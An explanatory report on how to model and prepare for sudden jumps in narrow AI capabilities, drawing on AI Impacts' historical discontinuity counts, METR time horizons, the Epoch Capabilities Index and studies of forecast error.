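# Sudden jumps in narrow AI capabilities: how to model them and how to prepare for them

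## What counts as a sudden jump, and why planners ask

A sudden jump in a technology, also called a discontinuity, is progress on some measure that arrives far earlier than the past trend implied. Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) leave such jumps out. Forecasters use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past performance and extending it. A jump model keeps the steady trend but adds rare, large improvements at random times, so an ability such as proving theorems or finding flaws in software can advance by several years of expected progress in a single step.

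The difference matters most to people who have to prepare. A health ministry may want hospitals to replace vulnerable software, or a regulator may need staff who can test AI models. The preparation time is the wait between deciding on such a measure and having a protection that works. If that wait is two years and the capability arrives two months after the decision, the protection comes 22 months late.

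### Where the question comes from

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for the field, makes the case for jump models in a passage on job automation. Earlier studies had estimated how many jobs AI could take over, but few had considered extreme displacement of workers. The paper argues that models accounting for discontinuous progress in narrow domains could help policymakers and organisations prepare for unforeseen scenarios. It makes this argument in one sentence, without a worked example.

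Among topics that merit in-depth study, the agenda also asks which indicators or milestones would precede discontinuous progress towards radically transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Spotting a jump in advance is a separate task from allowing for jumps in a model, and an organisation could succeed at one but fail at the other.

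The agenda came out of a Delphi survey, a method in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then score or revise them. Thirty-two experts in economics, technological forecasting, AI forecasting and foresight were invited. Fifteen answered the opening questionnaire, and 12 of those then scored the resulting research questions from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. The average importance score was 3.83. Questions about how to model AI progress scored below average, at 3.29 to 3.76, while the question of how best to validate forecasts scored highest, at 4.62.

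These scores are weak evidence against jump models. The experts scored a general question, "How can we model AI progress?", and Gruetzemacher and colleagues added discontinuous progress only when they wrote up the agenda. Nine people scored the question, with a standard deviation of 0.83, which gives a standard error of about 0.28, four times the gap between its score of 3.76 and the average. The validation question's lead is more reliable, since it scored roughly three standard errors above the average. That lead is awkward for anyone who wants to model jumps, because forecasts of rare events can seldom be checked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also cautioned that self-selection probably affected the results, with people who build or run forecasting platforms over-represented among those who replied.

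### Measures of AI capability

To identify a jump, researchers need a measure of the capability and a record of how that measure has changed over time. The most common measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. That is seldom long enough to establish a trend against which to identify a jump.

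A capability index gets round the problem by merging many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41. When several models have results on the same two benchmarks, Epoch AI can compare them to see which benchmark is harder, and it gives a model a higher index score for doing well on harder ones. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale, whose units are arbitrary, by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, a score of 150. The index is well suited to checking whether AI progress in general has sped up, but it is poor at detecting a jump in one field, because a model could improve enormously on one benchmark and barely move on the merged scale. Epoch AI's separate scores for software engineering and mathematics are better for detecting such jumps.

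METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled contractors as they attempt most of the tasks. An AI agent, which is a model given tools and left to work through many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

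A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert about two hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. On tasks it completes, an AI agent is typically several times faster than a person. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

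The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated time horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length increases from two to 30 minutes. A rise in time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. A model whose time horizon rises through this range could appear to leap when its underlying ability had grown only modestly.

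All of these measures cover particular kinds of work, and results can differ widely between narrow domains, which are bounded fields of ability such as protein structure prediction or legal drafting. According to METR (2026), time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Growth remains exponential on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on work that calls for judgment,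 which a forecaster could hardly have seen from the software figures alone. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

### A break from trend, a fast rate and an early date

People call progress sudden for at least three different reasons, which Aryeh Englander separated in a post summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. Progress may break sharply with its previous trend, it may be fast whether or not it breaks with that trend, or it may take little calendar time to reach some point of interest.

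A discontinuity is a break from the past rate of progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI, gives the usual way to measure its size, which is the number of years that progress at the past rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. This measure compares a system with the systems before it. In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts says she sees no reason to think it important that an ability appears abruptly during training if the finished model is no further ahead of its predecessors than usual.

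The heights of ancient buildings show that a large break from a past trend can still take decades to unfold. Grace (2020) found that the tallest structures took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13, after which the Egyptians built five successive record-breaking pyramids in about a century, from the Pyramid of Djoser at 62.5 metres to one at 146.5 metres. Reaching Djoser's height would have taken some 43,000 more years if heights had kept rising by the same number of metres per century, or about 11,500 if they had kept rising by the same percentage. Either figure is a vast discontinuity, but Grace thinks the more basic event was a change in the growth rate, which only began with Djoser's pyramid. A lasting change in the rate of progress is called a trend break. The old rate is still a fair guide to the future after a one-off discontinuity, because progress resumes at that rate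 from a higher level, but it is misleading after a trend break.

Progress in AI can be fast without breaking from its trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Six years at that pace multiply the time horizon by more than a thousand, so a model may astonish its users and still be on trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. If it lasts, a fall of that size is a trend break, but it can happen without a sudden jump in any single model.

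Chess is the best case of an early date with neither of the other two. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line, which passed the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite this as a rare success in AI forecasting. The event came two years after the book and followed a trend three decades old.

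Surprise is a poor test of whether a capability has jumped. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Within two months METR had put its successor, Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. At a doubling every seven months, going from five hours to 12 should have taken almost nine months. It took two and a half, so Opus 4.6 appears to have arrived about six months early. But the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could have been anywhere from not early at all to nearly two years ahead of the trend.

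The three senses have different consequences for a planner. Suppose a protection takes 24 months to build and the dangerous level of ability is three doublings away, at eight times today's time horizon. The planner has 21 months of warning if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about 11 if it doubles every 3.6 months. A protection started today would be late in both cases, but a planner who knew the trend could have worked out the latest safe starting date and begun by then. If one new model can cover all three doublings, the planner can't work out that date from the trend, and has to decide when to start on other grounds, such as how bad the outcome would be and how much it would cost to start early.

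People may not respond to a steady trend either, because slow change gives them time to get used to each step. A conspicuous jump might alert them to the need to act, though perhaps late.

### Narrow jumps and transformative AI

The agenda's question about indicators concerns only the largest outcome, and the terms for it need some care. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, start from what they call practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. They then grade AI by how broad and how extreme such a change could be:

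- Narrowly transformative AI could bring irreversible change mainly within one domain or sector, as nuclear weapons did in warfare.
- Transformative AI could do so across most important aspects of life. Their historical parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and a pervasive rise in productivity would be a key sign.
- Radically transformative AI could, in addition, radically alter the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

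*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) instead defines transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in half or more of economically useful work. This definition is easier to use in a survey, but it leaves out anything like nuclear weapons.

The levels describe potential effects on society, whereas a discontinuity describes a change in a measure of progress, and neither implies the other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of AI surveillance could irreversibly change the power of states with no further technical advance. Conversely, a model might find exploitable flaws in common software several years ahead of trend. Attackers who got hold of it might shut down hospitals and payment systems for months, until vendors repaired the flaws and ordinary life resumed. That would be a grave event and a true discontinuity, but not a transformation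 at any level. If the model permanently changed how states fight or spy on one another, it would count as narrowly transformative, but it might not lead to any broader transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that nuclear weapons, for example, did not lead directly to any more broadly transformative technology.

Their account leaves open why some technologies, like steam power, spread until they reshape whole societies while others stay contained. It also allows that discontinuous progress could bring radical effects without lesser ones beforehand to serve as warning signs. Preparation would then look quite different, since nobody could wait for a merely transformative AI to show that a radically transformative one was coming.

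## How jumps are measured and how common they have been

The most complete count of sudden jumps in technology is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which was expanded until 2020. Katja Grace and her colleagues took 38 measures of progress, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and calculated how far each new record was ahead of the previous trend. They wanted a base rate for AI, meaning how often such jumps have happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters can start from that rate and then consider what is special about AI.

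### The years-of-progress yardstick

A researcher first chooses a measure, such as the weight of cotton that one worker can clean of seeds in a day, and looks for its record values over time. For each new record, the researcher then decides what the trend had been up to that date. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats trends as straight lines or exponential curves unless the data clearly follow some other shape. The past rate is the average rate of progress between the previous record and an earlier one, which the researcher picks as the start of the trend.

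Suppose the previous record was *y*₁ in year *t*₁, the new one is *y*₂ in year *t*₂, and the past rate was *r* units a year. The size of the jump, in years, is

(*y*₂ − *y*₁) / *r* − (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

The first term is how long the improvement would have taken at the old rate, and the second is how long it actually took. If the trend is exponential, the first term is ln(*y*₂/*y*₁) / *g*, where *g* is the yearly growth rate.

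In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, progress had averaged 2 units a year, and a new development reached 800 units five years later. The trend implied 610 by then. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the researcher had instead modeled past progress as growth of a third of a percent a year, the discontinuity would have been about 81 years.

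The formula subtracts the time that actually passed, so catching up after a lull doesn't count as a discontinuity. If the 600-unit record had stood for a century before the jump to 800, the discontinuity would be zero, even though people who had seen no progress in all that time would have been poorly prepared for the jump. The method also requires at least two earlier records, so it can't measure the first appearance of a new kind of thing.

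A jump of ten to a hundred years counts as moderate, and anything above that as large. A researcher then judges whether the jump is robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would include the new record. Book production in medieval Europe fails this test because the data are noisy and come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years. A point a century ahead of the best-guess curve is therefore not very surprising, even just after the invention of the printing press. Printing more clearly caused a trend break, in which the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43.

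### How the measure and the curve change the answer

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried a 140-character message at a speed 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend. But the cable needed 16 hours to carry 98 words, and Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have gone faster by ship.

Nuclear weapons also show a jump on one measure but not on another. Weight for weight, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to about twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress on an exponential trend, and more than 3,000 years on the alternative trends. It found no clear progress on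 cost. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920. The same energy from a 1946 atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 if the full cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by then. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the casing and other parts of a finished bomb.

One explanation, in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care most about. That search keeps progress smooth when there are many small improvements to find, and armies cared more about cost than about explosive power per kilogram. But the cost trend would have been of little use to anyone planning a city's defences in 1945, when a single aircraft could suddenly destroy the city. Planners should use the measure that tracks the danger, even if another shows a smoother trend.

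The assumed curve can matter as much as the measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* follows the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. Under the usual assumption that the trend starts as a straight line and later becomes exponential, their cargo capacity shows eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years, and their weight shows six. The biggest came in 1860 from HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two iron-hulled armoured warships, whose capacity was 77 years ahead of the trend. A hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it reaches infinity on a particular date, fits the same data with no jump above ten years and reduces *Warrior*'s lead to nine years.

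The hyperbola fits because one divided by the cube of a ship's capacity fell in nearly a straight line. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve implies ships of unlimited size, so a ship can be ahead of the trend by at most the number of years left until then. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian steamship launched in 1858, was 416 years ahead of the exponential curve but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, the most that the hyperbola allowed. Ships did not keep growing that way, and none longer than the *Great Eastern* appeared until 1899. A forecaster who trusted the hyperbola in 1858 would not have been very surprised by the *Great Eastern*, but would have been badly wrong about ship sizes for the next forty years.

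### What the count found

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. AI Impacts counted 88 such jumps, including 39 of more than a century. The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust, and 14 to be both robust and large. Those 14 jumps came from ten events, because a single event can set records on several measures at once.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
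|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
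| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7, the first intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

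About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, and the average trend had about 0.001 of them a year. At that rate, someone who followed a hundred trends for a decade would expect to see one. Though rare, these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one.

Fame is a poor guide to which advances were sudden jumps. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before the drug came into wide use. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of communication cables both rose smoothly.

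Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of more than ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, using the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. The most notable jump was one of four years in 2008. Part of it came from faster computers, because the Swedish association that ran the tests had moved some programs to them at about the same time.

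The other AI case is AlexNet, a neural network that won a yearly image-labelling competition in 2012. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, when no program in the previous two years had got below 25%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet was three years ahead of trend if the error rate is assumed to follow a straight line, four if its logarithm does, and six if its reciprocal does. Two earlier competitions are too few to show which assumption is right.

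Large jumps often coincided with a change in the rate of progress. In Grace's quick tally, 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) puts explosives at 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 and 5 million times in 1960. If the link is real, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress, which leaves less time to recover from the jump itself.

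Grace cautions that the link needs checking, and part of it may come from the method. AI Impacts keeps using the old rate until there have been two jumps in a row, so it tends to count an abrupt rise in the rate of progress as one or two jumps, even if no single advance stands out from those that follow it.

### A less selective sample

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and searching online for images of abrupt graphs. It also offered between $50 and $500 for strong historical examples, as Discover reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. This method finds more jumps than random sampling would, so AI Impacts treats the rates of jumps in its investigation as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

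Nuño Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big discontinuity, including aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

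Sempere then assumed that a closer study would find a third of the big ones to be large and robust. That leaves four technologies in 50, which he rounded up to about 10%. The assumption seems reasonable. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already examined eight of the 50, including seven that Sempere had classed as big, and had found jumps in three, all large and robust. But eight cases are very few. Sempere also appears to have based his one-third on AI Impacts' finding that 32% of its trends had a large, robust jump, so the two studies are less independent than their similar results make them seem.

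Sempere's yearly rates depend heavily on the date he counts from. Among technologies that had a big jump, the average wait after first mention was 1,055 years, which implies a chance of about 0.1% a year. The average falls to 88 years, or about 1% a year, if he leaves out printing and counts from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever is later. For AI, he guessed a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point and, if there is one, a chance of about 2% a year. He raised these figures above his base rate because of what he knew about AI, and admitted that he had no principled way of doing so.

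### Applying the record to AI

The expected frequency of jumps in AI depends heavily on whether these rates are applied per year or per new record. Suppose that new models set ten records a year on some benchmark. A large and robust jump should then come about once in a thousand years at the rate of 0.001 a year, but about once in seven years at the rate of 1.4% of new records. The historical trends don't show which rate to use, because records in most of them came far less often than they do in AI.

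The rate of progress also varies widely between fields. The think tank ITIF (2020) summarised a study by Singh, Triulzi and Magee that used patents to estimate how fast 1,757 kinds of technology improve. The slowest, mechanical treatments for hair removal and wrinkles, improved by 1.9% a year, and the fastest, the management of client-server networks, by 288.8%. At these rates, ten years would improve the slowest by about a fifth and the fastest nearly 800,000-fold.

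AI progress is relatively fast. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by 80,000 Hours, lists Epoch AI data showing that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Time horizons doubled at the same pace between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be an improvement of about 145,000 times, taking a model from two-hour tasks to tasks that need about 145 years of a person's working time. A commenter on Sempere's post made a similar calculation for spending. A secret American AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion in 2020, ten thousand times the roughly $100 million cost of the largest known projects. Even that leap would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in the computing power used for AI.

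AlexNet could hardly have made a ten-year jump either. It cut the error rate by about nine percentage points, equal to about four years of progress, and a jump of ten years would have required an error rate near zero.

Much smaller jumps can upset a plan. If a protection is due three months before a dangerous model is expected, and the model arrives six months early, the protection comes three months late. Yet a six-month jump is a twentieth the size of the smallest that AI Impacts counted, so its upper bound on how often jumps happen doesn't apply to jumps this small. Finding them takes statistical tests on recent AI data that measure jumps in months.

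Jumps were more common in some kinds of measure than in others. Sixteen of the 38 measures were of product features that are desirable but not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Six measures were closer to a product's overall performance, and they had two jumps between them, neither of them large. If AI follows the same pattern, single benchmarks should jump more often than a capability index.

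That inference is less certain than it looks, because at least half of the 88 jumps were in the sizes of ships, bridges and tall structures. A rich sponsor can often break a size record by paying for something bigger, and the pattern may reflect this more than any general difference between narrow and broad measures.

Another commenter on Sempere's post considered the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for judging AI risk, because with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, someone can make nearly any development look smooth. The commenter preferred to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond, since steady progress in European shipbuilding did nothing to prepare the Aztecs. This is a fair criticism of smooth trends found only in hindsight, but some trends are visible at the time. Grace argues that a forecaster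 could have foreseen the intercontinental missile's 500-year jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and a ballistic missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all.

### Whether AI is a special case

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts start from the low base rate of jumps when they consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. They then ask whether AGI differs from other technologies in a way that makes a jump more likely. As of 2020, no argument they had seen convinced them that it does, but they consider the question open.

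One argument for expecting sudden jumps is that humans achieve far more than chimpanzees after a short period of separate evolution. If the main difference is brain size, a moderate increase in computing power might bring a disproportionate gain in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so it is a poor guide to what happens when developers aim for those abilities directly. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. And if extra hardware improved ability that much, developers would be using huge amounts of it long before AGI. This last point has held up, as developers have since added computing capacity rapidly.

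Others expect a jump because intelligence may depend on one simple insight that nobody has found yet. Grace and her colleagues answer that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. Another argument is that a developer who has built one AGI can quickly run many copies. They answer that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. They doubt that copying can create a jump, though it can amplify one that has already happened.

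Another argument for expecting jumps is that AI abilities are uneven. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to sell, it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could leap when the cars arrive. AI Impacts notes that the same should happen whenever one process replaces another, and that people can usually adopt the better parts early, as drivers did with computer navigation. It concedes that some strengths, such as a computer's speed, can't be passed on to a human driver in this way. This exception seems important for AI agents, because speed is of little use in an agent that makes too many mistakes to work alone, but once the agent is reliable enough, its users get the speed all at once.

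AGI might also start high on a measure with no history, a kind of jump that the historical count excludes. Grace and her colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, because an important new ability should also show up on a broader measure that does have a history, such as how well people can turn resources into profit.

Several of these replies rely on the observation that other technologies share the feature in question and seldom jump, so they are only as strong as the evidence that jumps are rare. When AI Impacts first published the replies in 2018, it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. By 2020 it had counted 88, and Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The replies also rely on counts of jumps measured in decades, so they have little bearing on jumps of a few months.

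The argument from thresholds is that steady improvement may cause a sudden jump in value, as when boats become able to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would barely change. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports this theory, though the cost of early nuclear weapons fits it. But the theory concerns what buyers gain, and people whom the gun might be used against would face a sudden change whatever its price.

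The last argument is that a feedback loop could form, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This would technically be a trend break, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, but it could feel like a jump if growth became fast enough. Grace and her colleagues reply that feedback loops are common and very rarely go far enough to dominate events. They would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop implied very fast growth. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a quantitative model of the loop that forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and how quickly superintelligence might follow. The December 2025 version puts the automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous version did, largely because AI Futures Project now expects AI to speed up research less before that point.

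## How smooth trend extrapolation works and how it has fared

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster picks an indicator, such as the price of solar panels or the time horizon of the best AI model, and plots its past values on a scale that puts them roughly on a straight line. If the indicator grows by a steady percentage, a logarithmic scale does this, because each doubling covers the same distance. The forecaster then fits a line, extends it to the date of interest and adds an error band to show how far the outcome might be from the line.

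Forecasters usually calculate the band from the residuals, the gaps between the past data and the fitted line. They assume, though they seldom say so, that future surprises will resemble past residuals in size and frequency. If the record contains no jump, the residuals are small and the band leaves almost no room for one. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that several studies found such bands too narrow even for ordinary forecasts.

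### How quickly the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond measured forecast errors directly, using cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made forecasts from past dates in each record, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the six most recent years of costs available at the time. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened.

Their model is a random walk with drift. If *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

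*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *μ*, the drift, is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock. Each shock is permanent. Suppose solar panels become 20% cheaper than expected this year. A forecaster who simply fits a line expects the price to return to it, whereas the random walk continues from the new, lower price at the usual rate. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

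Its forecasts go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the forecaster has slightly misjudged the drift. For a forecaster who estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from the accumulating shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error is five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, and nine times as large 20 years ahead.

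Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could account for the larger errors by assuming that shocks are correlated over time, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. They found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than this model implies. Some trends in their data changed abruptly, but not by enough or often enough to make forecasting useless.

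This result supports extrapolation, but it has limited relevance to jumps in capability because the study covered costs. An ability can leap while its cost stays much the same, as happened with nuclear weapons. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out.

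The technologies that improved fastest were also the hardest to predict. Among the fast ones, a typical yearly shock was worth roughly nine months of progress. If AI is similar, a model that arrives six months early, as Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have done, is within the normal noise around a trend. Forecasting from cumulative production instead of time doesn't remove the noise. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods, which usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

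A jump also distorts the forecasts that follow it. Suppose that over five years a technology makes five years' worth of ordinary progress, plus a one-off jump worth two more. A forecaster who estimates the annual rate of progress from that period will set it 40% too high, because the period contains seven years' worth of progress. The jump will look like a change in the trend until the data used for the estimate no longer include it.

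### Joining short benchmarks into a long trend

Most AI benchmarks saturate before they can show a trend of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that Epoch AI uses to get round this in its Capabilities Index. They collected 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted one equation to all of them:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

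*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope, *α*, sets how sharply scores rise with capability. It is steep if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. The sigmoid, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

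A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. No model has to take every test. GPT-2 would score zero on today's hardest mathematics problems, and a 2026 model would get nearly everything right on a 2019 test, but models from the years between have taken both easy and hard tests, so their scores connect the two ends of the scale.

The equation also explains why raw scores mislead people. If a benchmark has a slope of 2 and capability rises by 0.55 units a year, scores in successive years might be 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two would expect 40% in the third year and 55% in the fourth, and might mistake the actual 50% and 75% for a sudden acceleration.

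The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power, yet the capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Because the method doesn't assume a linear trend, the line is better evidence of steady progress than any single benchmark.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a true interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree represents the same change in temperature. Benchmark data can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. The criticism is sound, and Fithian's finding that the time-horizon scale is uneven is an example. A forecaster can still use the straight line to predict scores, since that requires only that the pattern continue. Claims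 that AI is speeding up or slowing down are more vulnerable to the criticism, because a different scale could bend the line.

Ho and colleagues tested their line by checking what it would have predicted in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible. Reasoning models set every new high over the following year, but this important new method pushed the index only slightly above the forecast. However, when the researchers let the line bend once, the rate after April 2024 was 0.69 units a year, just outside the confidence interval for the single line. That interval describes the uncertainty only if one line fits the whole record.

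The index also reveals little about any single domain. Claude models beat their predicted scores on a software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and fell short on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A leap on a single benchmark mostly ends up in the equation's residual rather than in the index. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index, because splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight.

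Anthropic's Claude Mythos seems to be a real case of a jump in a narrow capability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus calls it "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors" but notes that it is not far off trend on the Epoch index, which he takes as a reason for calm. But the coding result is more relevant to anyone who has to protect software.

### The time-horizon trend since 2025

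In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, which might have brought time horizons to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Progress was somewhat above trend, but there was no very large jump despite much bigger training runs. He also noted that the data fit a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to nearly the old rate.

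From a sensible reading of eight months of data, Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon, that rate would have led to one of between 15 and 16 hours by 20 November 2026. On that date METR published an update in which, according to Faisal, the best models managed tasks that take people about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, that is seven or eight months ahead of Greenblatt's forecast, though METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

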